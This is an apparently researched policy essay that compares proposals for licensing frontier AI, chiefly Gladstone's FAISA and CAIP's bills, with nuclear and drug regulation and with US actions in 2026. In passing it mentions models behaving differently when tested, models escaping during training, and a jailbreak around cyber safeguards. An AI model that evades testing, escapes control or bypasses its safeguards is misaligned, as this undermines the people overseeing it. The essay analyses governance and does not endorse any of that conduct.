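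The proposed agency would also have to work much faster than the NRC. TerraPower waited two years for the NRC's permission to build. At the growth rates estimated by CNAS and by Gladstone's 2023 survey, the training compute of leading models grows by a factor of 11 to 16 in two years.

Finally, the NRC has been able to learn from accidents. In March 1979, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, melted without a major release of dangerous radiation. The NRC then paid much more attention to operator training, emergency planning and small equipment failures that can grow into large ones. FAISA could also learn from incidents like the OpenAI breach, but not from the irreversible ones that Gladstone most feared.

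### Chips and fissile material

The plan's hardware controls have little to do with reactor licensing. TIME quotes Gladstone as saying that regulating the spread of advanced chips may be the "most important requirement" for long-term safety from AI. Harris and colleagues want a joint control regime with allies for the AI supply chain, much as the countries that export nuclear technology coordinate their rules. They also suggest that the government explore licensing chip exports only if the chips have built-in monitoring, which could reveal whether a buyer was using them in a large training run. Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media that such technology offers new ways to verify treaties.

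The breakout timeline also resembles "breakout time," the arms control term for how long a country would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. The 2015 nuclear agreement limited Iran's centrifuges and uranium stockpile to keep that time at a year or more. Gladstone's 18-month target applies the same idea to chips.

Chips are more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium than like fissile material (the uranium or plutonium in a bomb), although people often compare them with the latter. They are the equipment that makes the dangerous product, which in this case is the model's weights. Controlling advanced chips is plausible because they are hard to make and come from very few suppliers. But unlike centrifuges, which few people have an innocent reason to own, chips have many harmless uses, and companies buy them by the hundred thousand.

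The IAEA has for decades treated eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, but the equivalent for Gladstone's example, about 1,100 chips in 2024, shrinks as algorithms improve. A country must also enrich more uranium for each additional bomb, while anyone with a model's weights can copy them for almost nothing. Chip controls can therefore delay the first dangerous model but do very little once its weights are public.

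Gladstone saw that heavy regulation could strengthen foreign chip makers and so weaken American influence over the supply chain. According to Mowshowitz, Gladstone rejected more intrusive monitoring for this reason. He asked why China would join an arrangement that the United States and its allies had designed to stay ahead, and found no answer in the plan. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty at least offered countries without nuclear weapons help with civilian nuclear power in return for not acquiring them.

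Nuclear law has also been used to control knowledge. In 1979 the government used the Atomic Energy Act to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, then dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Gladstone's idea of blocking research on efficient training would probably also fail to keep the information from spreading, and many more people could rediscover it. Existing nuclear law offers only limited help with AI, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* ranks the Atomic Energy Act among the government's less promising existing powers.

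The plan as a whole is closer to nonproliferation policy than to the NRC's work, though the two overlap because the NRC also guards nuclear materials against theft and licenses their export. FAISA's licensing is the part of the plan that most resembles reactor regulation.

### Drug approval as a rival model

Some advocates of licensing prefer the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a model, which decides whether companies may sell medicines and high-risk medical devices. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) examined how well FDA oversight would suit foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build other products. Based on a literature review and interviews with 20 experts, it found that these models may pose risks to the public equal to or greater than those of Class III devices, the FDA's highest-risk group, which includes pacemakers.

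The best reason for choosing the FDA is that it can approve a drug without a full explanation of how it works. The agency relies on trials that start with a few people and expand as evidence accumulates, and it keeps watching for harm after approval. This approach suits AI better than a reactor safety analysis, because developers can observe what an AI model does far more easily than they can explain it. The FDA also weighs a drug's benefits against its risks, so it considers the harm of refusing a useful product.

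Drug-style approval is poorly suited to the kind of harm Gladstone was concerned with. A trial on a few thousand patients can detect a side effect that harms one in a hundred, but a similar trial of an AI model may never include the one user who wants to build a weapon. Unlike a drug, a model may also behave differently when it is being tested. And approval before sale comes too late for a model that is dangerous inside the laboratory, so FAISA would still need to license training.

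The Federal Aviation Administration is another possible model. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that in June 2026 Anthropic proposed government testing similar to the FAA's. Whichever of these agencies it used as a model, the government would still have to develop tests that people can trust.

### The NRC's record

Many people in the nuclear industry see the NRC as an example of how licensing can stifle a technology. NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent about $500 million preparing one design for the agency's approval. In Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, President Trump complained that only two of the reactors the NRC had authorized since 1978 had entered commercial operation. He criticized the agency for charging applicants by the hour and for trying to protect the public from the most remote risks.

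Regulation was one of several causes. Electricity demand grew more slowly after the 1970s, and high interest rates made large plants expensive. In *How the Trump Administration Is Reshaping Nuclear Oversight*, a Kleinman Center for Energy Policy interview from before construction started at Kemmerer, former NRC chair Allison Macfarlane dismissed the more recent interest in new reactors as "mostly talk". The agency's defenders can point out that no American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island.

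Congress tried to speed up licensing with the ADVANCE Act of July 2024. In it, Congress told the NRC to add efficiency to its mission and to avoid unnecessarily limiting nuclear power, and cut the hourly fees for advanced reactors. The NRC's new Part 53 rule gives companies a route to a licence that is not designed around large water-cooled reactors. Congress ordered that rule in January 2019 and gave the NRC until the end of 2027 to finish it, and nearly nine years is far too long for rules on frontier AI.

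Executive Order 14300 went further by setting an 18-month limit on decisions about new reactors. The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* objects that orders in 2025 also had the White House budget office supervise the NRC's rules. The NRC must now consult the Defense and Energy departments about radiation limits, though the institute considers both inexperienced in the subject and keen to see AI adopted quickly. Guerra and Khlaaf criticise the move away from two long-standing principles, that any radiation dose carries some risk and that operators should keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, because neither has a well-tested replacement.

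In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the five commissioners. Hanson said the president had given no cause and had broken with law and precedent. Hundreds of staff also left the agency.

Licensing did become faster. The Department of Energy's *NRC Issues Construction Permit for TerraPower's Natrium Advanced Reactor* reports that the safety review came in 11 percent under budget. In November 2026 the NRC approved four gas-cooled reactors in Texas, its third construction permit for an advanced design that year. Newsroom America's *NRC Issues First High-Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactor Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years* (2026) quotes the chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying the agency had kept to an 18-month schedule.

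A licensing agency can work much faster than the old NRC did. It is less clear whether the faster reviews are as good, because better management, the 2024 act and White House pressure would all shorten them, and none of the new plants is operating yet. The lesson about independence matters more for FAISA, because a president who can hurry reactor permits could also hurry a licence for a favoured AI company or hold up a rival's. In June 2026 the government restricted releases of new models without any licensing statute. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls this a de facto licensing scheme. A statute would at least give companies published standards and a right of appeal.

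### Bad execution and regulatory capture

Mowshowitz thought the plan left some objections unanswered, the strongest being that the government would execute it badly. In his view, interest groups rewrite a careful proposal before it passes, officials apply it in ways its designers never intended, and later changes make it worse. He also worried about regulatory capture, which he thought could happen even if the rules hurt the big labs at first.

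The NRC's history offers evidence for both worries. Critics thought the AEC was too close to the industry it promoted, the industry thought the NRC, its successor, was too cautious, and since 2025 complaints have focused on political control. Expensive licensing also favours wealthy applicants. TerraPower is a newcomer, but it has a billionaire founder and a federal commitment of up to $2 billion.

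Mowshowitz accepted that doing nothing is often better than what a government will actually do. He thought frontier AI was an exception because the danger was great and might be impossible to stop by the time it was obvious. He also argued that waiting would lead to more intrusive regulation. Today a government can watch a small number of large data centres, but once dangerous models have spread it would have to control every device able to run one.

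This is a good reply to people who share his estimate of the danger, but it will not persuade those who don't, since they have no reason to accept a badly run agency to reduce that danger. It also leaves out how a bad agency would improve. Congress did correct the AEC's conflict of interest, but only twenty years after creating the conflict, and a frontier AI regulator with a similar flaw would probably not have that long.

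## The model bill of 2024 and federal policy since

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington group that lobbied for legislation against catastrophic risks from AI, announced the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act on 9 April 2024, four weeks after Gladstone published its plan. The bill would put much of that plan into law. It was model legislation, which any member of Congress could take up in whole or in part. According to CAIP's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), the bill corresponds to the plan's fourth line of effort, which contains FAISA, although CAIP did not agree with everything Gladstone had suggested. The bill would create an agency also called FAISA, under an administrator whom the president would appoint and the Senate would confirm.

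### Four tiers and four permits

Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2024) goes through the bill section by section. A low-concern system, initially one trained with less than 10^24 FLOP, would face no restrictions. That limit is ten times the one in Gladstone's example, though Mowshowitz still wanted it higher. Above the limit, the developer of a medium-concern system would register its training plan in advance and test the model every month. If the model scored 80% on any of the listed benchmarks, it would become high-concern, and the developer would have to stop training and report it.

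The high-concern tier covers systems whose capabilities could pose major security risks, and systems at or very near the frontier. Because this definition depends on capability, better algorithms would not make it outdated, as they would a fixed compute limit. Developers would need separate permits for the hardware, the training run, possession of the weights, and deployment, whereas Gladstone proposed approval only before training and before deployment. Any substantial change would require a new application. Existing systems would be exempt.

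Three officials, chosen at random and known as "AI judges", would decide each application within 60 days. A company that lost could appeal to a board and then to the courts. The NRC's reviews take far longer, but the drafters allowed for the possibility that the new agency would lack the staff to meet its deadline.

The judges would score applications against criteria that the agency would write and update at least once a year. For a training permit, the criteria include a theory of how the model's capabilities will develop, a plan to halt if they develop differently, and measures to keep the model from escaping during training. The applicant's reputation would count too. Mowshowitz was uneasy about this because the agency could refuse a company that had followed every rule, and he could imagine an administration using that power against Elon Musk or newcomers. But he thought companies would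 find ways around any purely technical set of rules.

Developers of specialised systems, such as those for self-driving cars, weather forecasting, fraud detection and image generation, could use a fast-track form of less than two pages. Mowshowitz thought image generators could be dangerous, and wanted eligibility to depend on what a system can do rather than what its developer says it is for. Jules Robins, who also read the bill at Mowshowitz's request, pointed out that a model trained for a narrow task such as predicting supply and demand might have to learn a great deal about the world to do it well.

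The agency would have 12 months to define "extremely high-concern" systems and 30 months to set requirements for deploying them. It would consider whether the developer had mathematical proof that a system was aligned, and whether the system was inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction. Mowshowitz thought no system that powerful could meet such conditions with current methods. The tier is therefore close to Gladstone's ban, except that CAIP left the threshold blank.

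As written, CAIP's bill was less strict on open weights than Gladstone's proposal. The agency would have to weigh the benefits of open release against the difficulty of withdrawing a dangerous model, and could not refuse automatically. Mowshowitz found this incoherent because the criteria for deployment include tracing how people use the model, preventing risky modifications and being able to shut it down, and a developer who has published the weights can do none of these. He thought the bill would in practice ban open release of high-concern models.

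The bill would impose a duty of care and strict liability on developers, with an exception for honest error. If several companies contributed to a harm, a victim could recover the full amount from any of them. The agency could also require insurance as a condition of a permit, a provision Gladstone's plan lacked. Officials would track high-performance AI hardware, though Mowshowitz wanted the bill to specify which chips counted.

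The criminal penalties would give a developer who expected to be rejected a reason not to apply. A developer who trained a model after the agency had rejected its application would face 10 to 25 years in prison, while one who never applied would, in Mowshowitz's reading, commit a misdemeanour punishable by at most a year.

The president could declare an AI emergency for up to a year, and only Congress could extend it. During that time the government could suspend permits, seize weights, restrict access to hardware or halt frontier development.

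### The fight over the agency's discretion

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Prior restraint means stopping speech before it happens, so his objection depends on how far courts treat building and releasing a model as speech. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, called it the most authoritarian technology bill he had read in his career, citing specific clauses.

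If Congress strikes down an agency's rule, the agency may not issue another that is substantially the same. Under CAIP's bill, a rule would count as different if it changed one material threshold by 20%. So if Congress rejected a limit of 10^25 FLOP, the agency could reissue it at 1.2×10^25. When the compute of leading models grows fourfold a year, that difference is about seven weeks of growth. Mowshowitz, who defended most of the bill, called this "clearly shenanigans" and wanted the clause removed.

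Another clause would let a judge set aside a rule that tightened a definition only on clear and convincing evidence that setting it aside would pose no major security risk, or that the administrator had exceeded the law. Chilson's criticism is strong here. Congress can reasonably let an agency write its own criteria for a technology that changes every few months, but only if Congress and the courts can correct the agency afterwards, and these clauses make that harder for both.

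Mowshowitz judged the bill forceful, flawed and thoughtful overall. He strongly supported permits, requirements that rise with capability, and criminal penalties for knowing defiance. He was less sure how much discretion the agency should have. An acquaintance of his with experience in political work thought the bill was professionally drafted and "a very good v1", but that building a new agency was a serious mistake when an existing one could do the job sooner.

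### The 2025 redraft and the end of CAIP

CAIP published a new version, the Responsible AI Act, on 29 April 2025. Jason Green-Lowe, its executive director, called it more "Republican-friendly" because it relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy. Before deploying a frontier system, a developer would hire an independent auditor to certify its safeguards against catastrophe. A small federal office, now called the Frontier AI Administration, would review the audit and could demand more safeguards or block deployment.

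The new draft would also apply to far fewer companies. The Center for AI Policy (2025) exempted anyone spending less than $1 billion on training, as well as developers of narrow systems. Private groups could sue only over disasters that caused them at least $1 billion in tangible damage, and the emergency provisions included compensation for innocent parties. Wholesalers would have to report sales of 100 or more specialised AI chips in a quarter, so that the government would know who was accumulating them.

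Private auditors would ease the staffing problem, but each developer would choose and pay its own auditor, who would have a reason to be lenient. Green-Lowe answered that the federal office would employ people able to judge whether an audit was accurate and complete. The government would still have to recruit scarce experts, though fewer than if it did all the testing itself.

No member of Congress appears to have introduced either version. *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a Politico report from the launch that the first draft had no congressional sponsors. In December 2024 Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced a bill for an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, but it did not pass. Green-Lowe criticised the bill for covering only the misuse of AI for weapons of mass destruction and leaving out misalignment.

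By spring 2025 Green-Lowe's team had held 406 meetings with congressional offices. He wrote that talk of a pause on superintelligence produced "blank stares", while mandatory audits got a respectful hearing, and that binding rules of any kind were at the edge of what Congress would discuss. Donors did not renew their support, and CAIP announced in its newsletter, *AI Policy Weekly #77*, that it was closing. Hiring mistakes and internal disagreements had also hurt the group. Its bills presumably survived as templates, but nobody was left whose job was to promote them.

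### Greg Allen's forecast

In March 2024 the think-tank analyst Greg Allen told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to outlaw training runs above a compute threshold. Federal policy at the time used thresholds to trigger reporting duties, and he did not expect that to change without "some kind of exogenous shock".

For two years, policy moved further away from a ban. President Trump revoked the Biden order that contained the reporting duties. In early 2026, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, the White House told Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", an instruction that would have ruled out FAISA.

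In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company restricted access to it. Officials at first disagreed about how seriously to take it. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and made the director of the National Security Agency responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models".

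Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government would help choose. An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. The order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model before its public release, though many summaries describe the 30 days as a review before public release.

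The government acted much more forcefully ten days later, on 12 June, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, a commercial version with strict safeguards. Officials cited a possible jailbreak, a way around the safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. According to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026), the United States had never before applied export controls to an AI model. By 1 July, the department had reversed its ban on Fable 5.

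OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-5.6. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, saying that the government had asked it to. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch.

Allen's forecast has held up well. The government has still not banned any training run, and companies may train models of any size. Federal policy moved toward control only after a shock. Officials then intervened at release rather than at training, and they focused on what a model could do rather than how much compute it had used.

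### "Voluntary in name only"

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), written by Adam Conner for the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing. Conner concedes that no single step does so and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but says that after June every developer knew what could happen to a company that released a model without the government's approval. Americans for Responsible Innovation went further in August, writing that the administration was "regularly preventing" releases based on unspecified criteria.

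The order seems to contradict them, since section 3(c) states that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But the clause limits only what officials may do under that section, and the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic under export control law. The order also creates no rights that companies could enforce in court. The disclaimer can therefore be accurate about the voluntary programme without protecting developers.

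Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, reached much the same conclusion as Conner, although he describes himself as predisposed to sympathise with the administration. In *Leviathan Waking*, he writes that he had thought the order created de facto licensing from the day Trump signed it, and that a frontier company now needs explicit approval. He also faults Anthropic for being politically naive, but notes that no part of the voluntary programme was operating when it released Fable, so the company had no procedure to follow.

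Strict licensing forbids an activity until an authority approves it, and no published rule does that for AI models. The public evidence that an equivalent exists in practice is mainly what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI that summer. It shows that the government can hold up a release when it wants to, but not how often it does. This is hard to settle because the administration kept its framework secret. It completed the framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The framework was still secret on 13 October, as Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions*.

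Conner and Ball both want Congress to pass a law. Ball points out that the real FDA must give a company written reasons from a list that Congress approved, and that the company can appeal. He doesn't want an FDA for AI, and would leave technical judgements to competing private bodies under public supervision. Conner would give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. Many early opponents of FAISA assumed that without a licensing agency, companies would decide when to release their models. Since June 2026, officials have instead had discretion over releases, without published standards.

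The export controls also gave a Chinese competitor a selling point. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Z.ai released an open model the next day and advertised it as free of such restrictions. They argue that the United States should regulate AI at home instead of denying it to foreigners, and they answer the usual warning about losing to China by noting that China already requires a security assessment before any public launch. More than 700 models had completed the required filing by the end of 2025. This shows that review before release need not stop an industry, but China's reviews also enforce political censorship, so they are a poor guide to how much a safety review would burden developers.

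### What Congress and the companies propose now

The most serious bipartisan proposal is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would publish safety frameworks and hire a licensed private auditor, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would certify the auditors. The auditors would check whether a company followed its own framework and whether its safeguards were adequate, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.

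The draft resembles CAIP's second bill without the permit requirement. ArcaMax reports that it would impose fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking the audit rules. A full year of maximum fines would total $365 million, which would cripple a company near the revenue threshold but be affordable for the largest labs. NetChoice, a technology industry group, generally supports the effort but fears that the audits would expose trade secrets.

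In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier AI part separately as the *FRONTIER Act*. The act (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) treats mitigation as acceptable if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Nobody can yet estimate that risk well, so the test would be hard to apply.

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about whether anyone should be able to block their deployments. OpenAI's blueprint of 2 June acknowledges early signs that AI is speeding up its own development, but the evaluator it proposes could not block a deployment, as the Institute for Security and Technology notes. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed that the government should be able to block or reverse deployments that fail its tests.

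In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the most far-reaching bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Reason's November 2026 article *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* described it as outlawing superintelligent systems and any others with the "precursor" traits it lists. The bill would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. None of these proposals has become law.

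| Proposal | Who decides | At what stage | Is approval compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAISA, as Gladstone proposed it | A new federal agency | Before training and before deployment | Yes, above a compute threshold |
| Great American AI Act draft | The developer, with a licensed private auditor checking | During development and use | No, but audits are |
| OpenAI's blueprint | The developer, after an evaluation | Before deployment | No |
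| Anthropic's framework | The government | Before deployment, with power to reverse it later | Yes, for models within its scope |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, through the ban itself | During development | The bill forbids the listed systems instead of licensing them |

Only Gladstone's proposal would require developers to seek permission before training a model. The Sanders and Casar bill also covers development, but through a ban. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) is currently the closest match to the NRC on inspection. It proposes federal examiners working inside the companies and hazard levels like those for nuclear facilities, but does not spell out a licence.

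### The plan's authors since 2024

Mark Beall and the Republican consultant Brendan Steinhauser co-founded Americans for AI Safety, a super PAC that began work on the day Gladstone's report came out. Super PACs may raise unlimited money to influence elections. This one hoped to raise millions and see Congress pass an AI safety law by the end of 2024, but Congress did not pass one. Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat, for *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety*, that Gladstone had no part in running the super PAC or timing its launch. By June 2025, Beall had gone to work for another advocacy group, the AI Policy Network, and testified on its behalf before the House committee on competition with China.

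In *America's Superintelligence Project*, published in April 2025, the Harris brothers examined what the government would have to do if it backed a national effort to build superintelligence. They warned that American labs and data centres were badly exposed to Chinese espionage and sabotage, and that developers still lacked reliable ways to control such a system. Both concerns were already in the 2024 plan, but the later report starts from the possibility that the government will help build the technology, which would give the government the same conflict of interest that the Atomic Energy Commission had.
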